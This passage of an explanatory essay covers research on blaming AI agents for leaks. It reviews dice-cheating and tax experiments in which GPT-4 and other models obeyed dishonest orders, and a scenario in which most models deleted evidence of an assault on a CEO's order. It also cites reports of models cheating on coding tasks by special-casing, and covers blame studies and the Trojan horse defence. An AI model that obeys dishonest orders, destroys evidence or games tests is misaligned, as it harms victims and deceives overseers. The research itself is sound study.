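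Outsiders cannot rule out a deliberate act in the WorkOS case, but that is a long way from having evidence for one.

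## Experiments on delegating dishonest acts to machines

There is no documented case of a leaker blaming an AI agent, so the nearest evidence on whether people would do it comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers gave people a small financial incentive to lie or act selfishly, and let some of them delegate the act to another person or a machine. People behaved worse when a machine carried out the act, and how much worse depended largely on how precisely they had to specify what they wanted.

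### Letting another person be selfish

Delegation can have this effect even when no machine is involved. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided themselves how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. People tended to hire the agents who shared the least, so they did not have to order anyone to be selfish.

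In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured whom people punish for a delegated decision. Groups of four students in Zurich had 20 points to divide. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one of 9 points each for A and B and 1 each for the two receivers. A could also hand the decision to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one receiver, picked at random, could spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the other players. In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40 percent of the time.

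| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A delegated and the die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B spared A about 69 percent of the punishment, although A could have guaranteed the fair split. Delegating to the die spared A only about 36 percent.

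When receivers could not punish anyone, 17 percent of A players delegated the choice to B, but when receivers could punish, 56 percent did. Delegating was the most profitable choice, with an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. In a ten-round version, the share of A players who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first half to 66 percent in the second, and receivers did not punish them more over time.

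Like B, an AI agent works out what to do from the situation, but it has no points to lose, as with the die. The sales manager's excuse may therefore protect her better if her directors see the agent as a colleague who made a decision than if they see it as a device she switched on.

### Four ways to report a die roll

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied delegation to machines in 13 experiments. The first two used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and had to report them, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

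In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple program, which they had to instruct in one of three ways. In the second, another 801 people took the same test but could choose whether to delegate. The table combines the two experiments. From the second experiment, its rows with a program include only the people who chose to delegate.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant decided | Participants who were honest |
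|---|---|---|
| The participant | What to report for each roll | 95% |
| A program following explicit rules | Which number to report for each of the six possible results | About 75% |
| A program learning from example data | Whether it should learn from honest reports, partly inflated ones or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a general goal | Where to set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

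Köbis and colleagues had expected the last two methods to produce more cheating, but they had not expected the share of honest participants to fall from 95 percent when people reported in person to 75 percent when they wrote explicit rules. A rule that turns every 2 into a 6 is as plain a lie as typing the 6 yourself. Having a program do the reporting therefore seems to make lying easier even when the instructions can't be vague.

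The dial matters most here because setting it is like giving a loose instruction. Participants who turned it towards profit never had to report a false number, because the program picked which rolls to change. The sales manager's hint about prices also leaves the agent to work out the wrongful step. If people at work behave like these participants, many who would never type "send them the price list" might still set a goal that makes a leak likely.

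The figure of 12 to 16 percent probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as a cheat six times in seven, or 86 percent of the time, which is about the rate of cheating in the experiments. But the participants were not setting it at random, because then only one in seven would have chosen the position for maximum profit. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated did so as much as possible. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The evidence that a vague goal makes cheating more common is therefore strong, but the exact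 percentage would be a poor guide to how often people would cheat in an office.

Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people in the second experiment would delegate if they could give vague instructions, but about half delegated whichever method they were offered. Participants used vagueness as cover when it was available, but were not more likely to delegate in order to get it.

People can also get a machine to cheat without instructing it to, by choosing one that has cheated before. In a supplementary experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, as the people in Hamman's experiments had preferred stingy ones, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. A manager could similarly choose an agent she knows is indiscreet. Her messages to it would then contain nothing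 incriminating, although her reasons for choosing it might still incriminate her.

### Who obeys a dishonest order

People normally instruct AI agents in words, which can be as exact as a rule or as vague as a dial setting. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for reporting die rolls, once for a human agent and once for an AI model. Participants said that about 25 percent of their instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate for explicit rules and far below the rate for the dial. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from the AI model than from the human agent.

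Some participants hinted at what they wanted. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". This is very close to the sales manager's loose instruction.

The researchers then passed the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The human agents earned a bonus for every report that matched what the writer wanted, so disobeying could cost them money. Humans and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96 percent of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible, humans obeyed 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 93 percent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

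A second set of experiments replaced the die roll with a tax declaration. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, which was taxed at 35 percent, with the tax going to the Red Cross. Human agents obeyed 26 percent of the orders to cheat fully, and GPT-4 obeyed 61 percent. This time people did ask the machine to cheat slightly more. On average they wanted it to declare 82.9 percent of their income, compared with 85.0 percent for a human agent.

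A human assistant who might refuse is therefore a safeguard, and a manager who gives the job to an obedient agent removes it. But an obedient agent should also make a worse excuse. Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring a person's responsibility by how much her action raised the probability of the bad outcome:

responsibility = (probability after her action − probability before it) ÷ (1 − probability before it)

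This measure explained punishment in their experiments better than the outcome or the players' intentions did. If nobody would have cheated without an order, and an order to a human agent raises the probability of cheating to 42 percent, the person giving the order bears 42 percent of the responsibility and the agent bears the rest. The same order to GPT-4 raises the probability to 93 percent, so the person giving it bears nearly all of the responsibility. The receivers in Zurich could see who had done what, but the directors of the pump company can't apply the measure unless they find out that the manager gave an order.

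Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse dishonest requests by adding one of three messages, either to the instructions a system's operator writes in advance or to the end of the participant's own instruction. The mildest message was a reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity", and the strongest was a ban on misreporting die rolls under any circumstances. Every variant worked well on GPT-4. Three other models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) still mostly misreported die rolls when told to, unless the ban came at the end of the participant's instruction.

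Someone who wants to cheat will not add such a ban, but an employer's software could attach one to every instruction. The ban would have to name the forbidden act, such as sending unreleased prices to outsiders, and a company probably has too many kinds of secrets to list. The broad rule against leaking in MJ Rathbun's instructions is closer to the reminder about fairness, which was much less effective.

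### Obedience in newer models

Those obedience rates apply to models that came out in 2023 and 2024. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models in January 2026 with a much more serious order. Each model played an agent that monitored staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm. An employee found evidence of fraud, went to confront the chief executive in the basement, and then wrote to a colleague that he was stuck and bleeding. The chief executive told the agent that a reckless employee had been "taken care of... permanently" and asked it to delete the man's messages.

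Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model. Twelve of the 16 models deleted incriminating messages in at least half of their runs, and the 16 models together did so in 105 of 160 runs, or 66 percent. GPT-4.1 deleted them every time, while GPT-5.2, a later model from the same company, never did and tried to get help for the injured man in all ten runs.

Two models appear in both studies. Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 percent of the orders to cheat fully at dice and deleted the evidence in seven of ten runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 percent of the orders to cheat but refused in all ten runs to delete the evidence. A model that refuses to help with an obvious crime may therefore still be dishonest in small matters. Agents would probably refuse an order to leak a price list less often than an order to hide an assault, because emailing a file to a buyer looks like ordinary sales work and the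 agent may have no indication that the file is secret.

Rivasseau's results come from a single scenario, and its instructions pushed the models towards obedience by telling them to obey the chief executive, protect the firm's profits and delete messages that could make the firm liable. Some models may also have realised they were being tested.

Models' behavior has changed considerably since then, at least when no one tells them to be dishonest. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how often 44 model versions cheated on programming tasks, mostly by writing a special case into the code. In 60 trials each, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) cheated 80 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 (July) cheated 1.7 percent of the time. Three Claude models from September and October never cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April) cheated every time.

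Nobody had told these models to cheat, so the results are relevant to claims that an agent misbehaved by itself. They make such a claim easier to believe about GPT-5.5 than about the newest Claude models, though cheating on a programming test is very different from leaking a file. The results are only indirect evidence about whether models obey dishonest orders, and nobody appears to have repeated the die-roll experiment with models from late 2026. If the newer models do refuse explicit dishonest orders, people who want something dishonest done have another reason to give vague instructions.

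### Whether delegating to a machine reduces punishment

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether people go easier on someone who has delegated to a machine. They gave 149 participants at a German university ten picture puzzles. Each participant then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's payment. The delegate was another participant for about half of them and an algorithm for the rest. The algorithm made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose payment was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 4 euros.

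On average, people gave a small reward even after a failure. In the machine group, they gave 0.85 euros to someone whose own answer had been wrong and 1.30 euros to someone whose algorithm had been wrong, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). In the human group, they gave 0.73 euros after a person's own failure and 0.83 euros after a human delegate's failure, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

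Feier and colleagues take this to suggest that delegating to a machine avoids punishment better than delegating to a person. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because they compared delegators with non-delegators within each group but did not test the difference between the groups. A rough calculation from the published averages and p-values suggests that if machines and humans gave equal protection, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five.

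The participants did not exploit the leniency, either. They delegated somewhat more often to the algorithm (56 percent) than to a human (46 percent), but the difference was not significant. Those who delegated were mainly people who thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

A human delegate gave much less protection here than in Zurich, probably because player B in Zurich chose the unfair split on purpose and the receivers could punish B for it. Feier's human delegates had only made mistakes, and nobody could punish them. The Zurich experiment therefore resembles a deliberate leak through a willing accomplice, while Feier's is closer to an accidental leak.

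In a later experiment, reported in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), people considered selfish decision-makers more responsible if they had followed advice from an AI rather than a human, but punished both equally. The experiment is closer to the case of the engineer at Meta, who acted on an agent's advice, than to that of the sales manager, whose agent sent the email itself. Delegating a decision can clearly reduce punishment, but there is little evidence that delegating to a machine reduces it more than delegating to a person.

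### No experiment on leaking

There appears to be no experiment on whether people leak secrets more readily, or guard them less carefully, when an AI agent sends the information. The existing studies measure small lies, selfish choices and wrong answers to puzzles. Cheating at dice could earn a participant at most 25 cents. Nobody lost a job over it, and only the researchers lost money. In the tax experiments, however, every undeclared dollar reduced a donation to charity.

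Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse, so the results may not carry over to leaks. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), groups playing a game with a shared risk cooperated more when artificial agents played for them. A leak of company secrets is partly a shared risk too, because it can hurt everyone who works there, including the person responsible.

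The largest omission from these experiments is careless set-up, which seems to fit most of the real incidents better than dishonesty does. A participant who turns a dial towards profit has at least some idea of what will follow, but an employee who gives an agent access to a whole drive may never think about leaks. The die-roll task has no equivalent of the permissions she should have checked.

*It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), one of two studies closer to the subject, compares how acceptable people find it to disclose private information when they send it themselves and when a personal AI agent finds it, writes the message and sends it. Its hypothesis is that using an agent makes people less willing to accept the disclosure, which would be the opposite of the result in the dice experiments. But finding a disclosure acceptable is different from leaking an employer's secrets, and people who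 dislike agents sharing private data may still set one up carelessly.

*Trilemma* (2026) puts AI agents in an invented company, with Slack messages and calendars, and makes them choose between telling the truth, protecting private information and finishing their task. This tests the agent's part in a leak, including whether it will reveal a secret to get a job done. Because the employees are fictional, the experiment cannot show how a real person would instruct the agent or try to restrain it.

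A direct test could adapt the die-roll experiments. Researchers could give each participant a mail agent and a folder with one confidential file, and pay them more if an outsider learned what was in it. Some participants would write exact rules for the agent, and others would only set a goal. The researchers could count how many participants locked the folder and how many files leaked, and record what participants told the file's owner afterwards. That last step would be new. None of these experiments made people explain themselves to someone they had harmed, so they didn't record how often people blame the machine.

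## Experiments on whom people blame when humans and machines err together

Blaming the agent helps the sales manager only if her directors accept the excuse. Researchers have tested how audiences divide blame between humans and machines, and participants blamed the human more in some experiments and the machine more in others. In nearly all of the experiments, participants read an invented story and rated the characters, and only one of the stories is about a leak.

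### Earlier findings on drivers and customers

The best-known earlier experiments are about cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had one driver at the controls and a second driver who watched and could step in. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, only the second driver erred, by swerving from a safe course into the pedestrian. In others, both erred, because the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second did nothing.

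In the first study, 786 Americans rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The table combines the two ratings, using averages from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018).

| Who drove and who watched | Who erred | Human's rating | Machine's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drove, machine watched | Machine only | 19 | 84 |
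| Machine drove, human watched | Human only | 87 | 16 |
| Human drove, machine watched | Both | 78 | 53 |
| Machine drove, human watched | Both | 73 | 57 |
| Machine drove, another machine watched | Both | – | 68 each |

When only one driver erred, people blamed that driver, and it hardly mattered whether the driver was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both erred, the human got more blame, mainly because people were more lenient toward a machine that shared control with a human. Two human drivers who both erred received blame scores of about 74 each, close to the score for a human who erred alongside a machine.

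The size of this effect is uncertain. The gap between human and machine was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, but 11 in the fourth and less than 3 in the fifth, which was by far the largest study, with 2,000 participants. Participants also put some blame on people who had no control. In the second study, the passenger of a fully automated car that failed to swerve scored 33.

Customers seem to judge a company more leniently when a machine is at fault. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) ran eight experiments comparing reactions to the same error made by an algorithm or an employee. In a preliminary study, 403 people rated an investment firm that had lost its clients' money. The average rating was 4.55 if a computer program had made the mistake and 3.63 if a financial manager had, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. When nothing had gone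 wrong, the firm's use of algorithms rather than employees made no significant difference.

Two other experiments measured behaviour. In one, 157 people read about a retailer whose charity campaign had called Covid-19 the "Chinese virus", and could then donate part of their 150-cent fee through the retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents if algorithms had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. In the other, 233 people were asked to suggest career advice for a website that had given poor couples bad financial advice. They offered an average of 3.19 suggestions after an algorithm's error and 2.49 after an employee's. This result is less reliable because the paper also gives an overall average of 2.52, which is too low for two groups of similar size.

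Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi attribute the leniency to people's belief that an algorithm is less able than a person to think and form intentions. People therefore hold the algorithm less responsible, which benefits the company. Customers were less forgiving when the algorithm had human traits such as a name, when it used machine learning, when its task was a matter of opinion, or when it interacted with people. These comparisons are between kinds of algorithms, so they show that leniency shrinks, but not necessarily that customers end up angrier than they would be at an employee.

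An AI agent that answers a sales mailbox usually meets at least three of the four conditions, and all four if it signs its emails with a human name. People will therefore probably forgive the company that uses it much less than they forgave the investment firm.

*When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), the researchers' summary for managers, also reports that customers reacted less negatively when technology supervised the algorithm. In Brooks's article *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan advises that when humans supervise it, "it may be wiser to not publicize it". That may protect a brand, but it would also hide who was supposed to check the machine.

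### Where the AI's share of blame goes

Directors can be angry with an AI agent, but they cannot dock its pay, and a court cannot make it compensate anyone. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign an AI's share of the blame after learning that it is not a legal person. They preregistered the study and recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree to act as jurors. Each juror read two of four invented cases and divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The jurors were then told about the AI's legal status and divided the fault again among the other three.

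In one case, an author's publisher advises him to share his unpublished novel only through view-only links, but the author forgets and emails it to friends as an ordinary file. One of them, an editor, uploads it to an AI system to get feedback that he can pass on. The company behind the system trains it on users' uploads unless they opt out. Strangers later get long excerpts of the novel from the system and post them online, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal. In another case, a restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password to a server he shares with a neighbour and asks it to fix his slow website. The agent frees up space by deleting the neighbour's business records.

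Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check in both of their cases, 69 (36 percent) assigned the AI some fault at least once. Jurors blamed the AI more often for the leaked novel (40 percent of answers) and the deleted records (37 percent) than for a fake kidnapping (16 percent) or a harmful weight-loss plan (10 percent), two cases in which the AI company had not contributed to the harm. One juror assigned the AI 65 percent of the fault for the deletion because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. This juror gave the AI blame that might otherwise have gone to its maker.

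Three jurors began with identical answers about the leaked novel, then went different ways when they could no longer blame the AI.

| | Author (victim) | AI company | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

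The juror in the second row gave all of the AI's 15 percent to the company. The juror in the third row kept the humans and the company in the same proportions by multiplying each share by 100 ÷ 85. The juror in the last row gave both the author and the editor larger shares than the third-row juror did, and gave the company less than its original share.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to the user or the victim instead of the company. If the company should absorb the whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers in which jurors had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. If jurors may instead scale up all the remaining shares in proportion, it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27 percent. The lower figure is the better measure of a real change of mind, because the higher one also counts jurors who only rescaled the remaining shares to add up to 100. Even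 that figure may be too high. Every juror lost the option of blaming the AI, so the study cannot show how many would have changed their answers anyway when asked a second time.

### Sharing responsibility with an AI

People who hear only about a junior employee and the agent they work with may not see a company or customer who could share the employee's blame. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, using four experiments with 1,801 people, but did not register their plans in advance.

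Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. An investigation traced the mistake to the team but did not establish which member had made it. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (all the second member's) to 100 (all the first member's). Some imagined being the first member. The effect size *d* in the table is the difference measured in standard deviations.

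| Study | Participants | Whose share | Beside an AI | Beside a human | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Participant's own | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Another employee's | About 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | As above | Another employee's | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Participant's own | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4, judging someone else | 601 in both versions | Another employee's | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
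| 4, judging oneself | As above | Participant's own | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

People consistently held a human more responsible when that person was paired with an AI than with a human colleague, even when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues find this remarkable because people normally try to shift blame away from themselves and many distrust AI.

The slider makes the finding look stronger than it is, because any responsibility people take from one member automatically goes to the other. If they consider software less responsible than a person, the human's share must rise, even if they are no angrier with her than before. The car experiments, which rated each driver separately, point to this explanation, since pairing a human with a machine mostly lowered the machine's blame. In the first bank study, participants on average also put slightly less than half of the responsibility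 on themselves and the rest on the AI. Taking the blame for an imaginary loan has no real consequences, whereas an employee who takes the blame may lose a job.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as less free to act than a human colleague. In the second study, this difference in perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point gap. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen a rating that justified their first answer.

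### What the user asked for

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much an AI decided for itself. British and American participants read about an AI that stole money by hacking bank accounts. They then rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100 for blame, how far each had caused the harm, and how well each could have foreseen it. About 160 people took part in the main comparison, and a different group read each version.

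| What happened before the AI hacked the accounts | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told it to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| It decided by itself to seek power, and chose hacking as a means | 49 | 73 |

A user who asked only for money received 37 points less blame than one who asked for the crime. The two requests differ much as a loose instruction differs from a direct one, except that the user who asked only for money had no bad intentions. The manager who wrote "Use your judgement" did, but to an audience that didn't know this, her message would look much like that user's request.

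In a further study with 160 people, the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. A human who carried out an AI's order to hack received a blame rating of about 87, much higher than the 47 for an AI that carried out a human's order. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack, the human received about 94 and the AI about 25.

Ratings also changed when one study added another possible culprit, the AI's developer, who had either ignored a test that showed the danger or skipped testing altogether. Participants then blamed the user somewhat less, but the AI hardly any less. The drop in blame for the user was significant when the user had asked only for money, although this version of the story added that the user had left the AI unsupervised. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants still blamed the user more than the developer.

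Another study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user who had asked only for money received a blame score of 28, down from 50 in the earlier study, although the user's actions were the same. The two studies used different groups of people, so the exact drop is uncertain. If the effect is real, an operator can reduce her blame by explaining an agent in more technical detail. This does not help her if she ordered the harm, since the user who did so still scored 93.

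### Why the findings conflict

The car and hacking stories differed in whether people blamed the human or the AI more, and what the human did wrong explains most of the difference. People blamed the machine more when the user had asked only for money, and when the driver was on a safe course until the machine swerved. They blamed the human more when the human was also at fault, by ordering the hack or failing to prevent a crash. The bank stories left open who had made the mistake, and participants leaned towards blaming the human.

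The AI's autonomy seems to matter less by itself. Carro and Lagnado use it to explain why blame moved from the user to the AI, but between the first and second versions of their story, the AI became free to choose a method and the user also stopped asking for a crime. In the third version, the AI had still more freedom and the user remained innocent, yet the ratings hardly changed. Better evidence that autonomy matters is that people blamed an AI 40 points less than a human for carrying out the same order, perhaps because they thought the AI was less able to refuse. But they may just be reluctant to blame software.

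Newer studies give little support to the idea that people excuse machines because they lack minds. Participants in the bank experiments attributed less of a mind to the AI than to a human colleague, but this did not explain how they assigned responsibility. The mock jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day assigned hardly any more fault to the AI.

The car and hacking experiments both let people blame the AI, so having that option cannot explain why the experiments differ. But a survey that offers the AI as an answer will exaggerate how much this excuse reduces the blame on humans and companies, because they bear all of it when somebody has to pay. The mock jurors disagreed mainly about which of them should bear it.

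The customer experiments, by contrast, measured attitudes towards a company, and compared its algorithm with its employee. The findings are therefore compatible, because a company can do better by blaming its algorithm than by blaming an employee, even if an employee who worked with that algorithm gets more blame than the algorithm does. But customers' leniency may not extend to juries. Nguyen and colleagues cite research suggesting that jurors hold corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

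People may also blame one party and want another to pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. At the end of their own experiment, they showed jurors how each division of fault would affect the victim's compensation. Under one rule, a defendant with at least 51 percent of the fault could have to pay everything the victim was owed, including the other defendant's part. Jurors could have helped the victim by raising the AI company's share of the fault to 51 percent.

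Few did this. Answers crossed the relevant line in 10 of 258 cases under such rules and in 3 of 131 without them. Together, the rules made an outcome that favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One juror raised the company's fault from 10 percent to exactly 51 and justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the novel safe, which the story never mentioned. Knowing about the money seems to change findings of fault only occasionally, though jurors who do change them may not admit why.

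### What a manager, a junior employee and a company could expect

Applying these results to a leak requires inference. None of the experiments tested an operator who blames her own agent. The participants learned the facts from a neutral story, whereas directors would hear about the leak from someone with a reason to lie. The experiments also didn't compare senior and junior staff.

The manager's excuse should work well if the directors believe that she set the agent up carefully. She would then be like the driver on a safe course, who scored 19 while the machine scored 84. If they learn that she gave the agent access to the whole company drive, they will see that both made mistakes and will probably blame her more than the agent. If her instruction was loose, her best hope is that the directors see it as an innocent request that the agent took too far, so she has a strong motive to paraphrase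 the message instead of showing it to them. Calling the agent "autonomous" should help her much less than convincing them that she asked for nothing wrong.

A junior employee who shares the mailbox with the agent is in a worse position if nobody can tell which of them sent the price list. The bank experiments suggest that people would assign him somewhat more than half of the responsibility and that he might accept it, which could make him a moral crumple zone. Pointing out who chose the agent's permissions would probably help him more than blaming the agent, because in the hacking story people blamed the user less when another person was also at fault. That defence is also fairer if he had no say in the permissions, but it may be hard to use against his own manager.

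The company will probably get more sympathy from customers by blaming software than by blaming an employee, but it may lose much of that advantage if the agent chats under a human name. Amazon did the opposite when it blamed "user error" for its outage, but it was also selling an AI agent. If customers sue over leaked data, some jurors may shift the agent's share of the fault to the employee who used it, or even to the customers who shared the data. The company may not benefit from this if its own carelessness comes out. In the hacking story, people thought a developer that had skipped its safety tests caused the harm about as much as the AI that stole the money did.

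## How courts and legislators treat the excuse

Courts have to follow rules about what each side must prove, and those rules can help or hurt someone who blames software. Criminal defendants blamed software long before AI agents existed, and some went free. In a civil case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. Since January 2026, California has barred civil defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own.

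### The Trojan horse defence

A Trojan is a program that looks harmless but hides a malicious function, such as letting a stranger control the computer. In 2003, several British defendants blamed Trojans for the crimes they were charged with. *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* (Brenner, Carrier and Henninger, 2005) describes this as a new form of an old defence that American lawyers call SODDI, for "some other dude did it". None of the cases involved a leak or an AI agent, but they show what can happen when a defendant blames software and the prosecution has to prove otherwise.

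The best-known defendant was Aaron Caffrey, a teenager from Dorset. In September 2001, an attack from his home computer overloaded the web server of the Port of Houston in Texas, which supplied data to ships' pilots and mooring companies. Prosecutors said that, because his girlfriend was American, he was trying to attack a chatroom user who had insulted Americans, and that he hit the port unintentionally when the attack passed through its server. The attack script had his girlfriend's name in it.

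Caffrey accepted that the attack had come from his computer and admitted belonging to a group of hackers, as Pinsent Masons' *Trojan defence convinces UK jury* reports. But he said other hackers had used a Trojan to take over the machine, launch the attack and plant the evidence. Neil Barrett, the prosecution's expert, found the script, logs of it running, and chat messages in which Caffrey apparently discussed the attack. He found no Trojan, no altered logs and no trace of a tool for wiping files. Caffrey replied that the Trojan could have erased itself. The jury acquitted him after three hours, according to The Register's *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (2003).

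Karl Schofield had much better evidence a few months earlier. Police had found 14 indecent images of children on his computer, and an expert then found a Trojan on it and concluded that the Trojan was responsible. Pinsent Masons' *Trojan horse defence results in child porn acquittal* quotes Schofield telling a local newspaper that the program had arrived the day before the images. Prosecutors accepted the expert's findings and dropped the charges.

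In another case, Julian Green's computer held 172 such images. His expert found 11 Trojans and a virus, according to Pinsent Masons' *Porn charges dropped with Trojan horse defence*. The Trojans opened unsuitable websites whenever Green started his browser. The prosecution offered no evidence against him, but accounts differ on why. The forensics firm that examined the computer for Green presented its findings as decisive. The prosecutor said that he did not accept them, but that other problems with the computer's history prevented him from showing that Green had downloaded the images.

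Schofield and Green could point to a program that existed, but nobody could find the one Caffrey blamed. The jurors who acquitted him only had to think that it might have existed, not believe that it did. A reporter who watched the first week of the trial thought the jurors couldn't follow the technical arguments.

In 2003, a jury also took only three hours to acquit the American accountant Eugene Pitts, who blamed a computer virus for errors on his own tax returns. Prosecutors said he had left out more than $630,000 of income over three years. The virus had not affected any of the returns he prepared for clients. An error that helps the defendant and affects nobody else should make a jury suspicious, for the same reason that a string of helpful leaks should worry the sales manager's directors.

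### Proving a negative

A criminal court in Britain or the United States may convict only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Caffrey therefore only had to raise the possibility of a Trojan, and the prosecution then had to persuade the jury to rule it out. "It's difficult to prove something hasn't happened," Barrett told The Register afterwards.

In most civil cases, the person suing only has to show that their version is more likely true than not. The autonomy excuse can therefore fail in a lawsuit but still prevent a conviction on the same evidence. In the earlier calculation with made-up rates, two helpful leaks in a row raised the probability that the manager was leaking on purpose to 57 percent. If a court could rely on such a figure, it would be just enough for a civil claim but far too low for a conviction. Real courts would also want evidence about the manager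 herself.

Brenner and colleagues distinguish two uses of the defence. A defendant can deny having done the act, as Caffrey did, or admit the act but deny the guilty state of mind that the crime requires. An accountant might admit that he filed false returns but say that malware had changed the figures without his knowledge. The sales manager can likewise deny sending the email and say that the agent did, or admit that she set the agent to work but say that she never meant it to send the price list.

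They advise prosecutors to examine the computer thoroughly before anyone raises the defence. If investigators find malware, they should establish what it could do, when it arrived and whether it ever ran. It may be impossible to prove that a Trojan did not put a particular file on the computer, so they should also look for evidence that the user did. For instance, an internet provider's records might show the download but no traffic to the malware.

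If investigators find no malware, they should look for signs that somebody erased it. A wiping tool overwrites a file so that nobody can recover it, but it cannot wipe itself, so an intruder has to delete the tool in the ordinary way, which may leave a recoverable copy. Wiping can also leave a gap in the computer's index of files. For example, if entry 20 of 294 is all zeros and the rest are intact, somebody may have wiped entry 20. Even then, the owner may have wiped a file that wasn't malware, perhaps for privacy or to hide a crime.

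The defendant's skills are relevant too. Someone who works in computer security and keeps a firewall running is less likely to have had a Trojan without noticing. But if police experts miss the malware the first time and find it the second, the defendant can reply that nobody could expect him to spot what they had overlooked.

A person can also prepare the defence in advance. Brenner and colleagues quote a 2004 article by Micah Joel, who had turned off all the security features of his home wireless network. He had already drafted a letter saying that somebody else might have used his connection, in case his internet provider accused him of downloading films illegally. A manager who gives an agent far more access than it needs can similarly say that the agent might have leaked the information, even if she didn't plan that excuse.

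The excuse is easier to believe about an agent than about a Trojan. Jurors had to accept that Caffrey's Trojan could launch an attack and then vanish, whereas nobody doubts that a mail agent can send mail. But a Trojan gets onto a computer without its owner's knowledge, while the manager installed her agent and gave it the files. She can't claim to be the victim of an intruder, so even a jury that believes her will hear that she created the risk.

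### Few later successes

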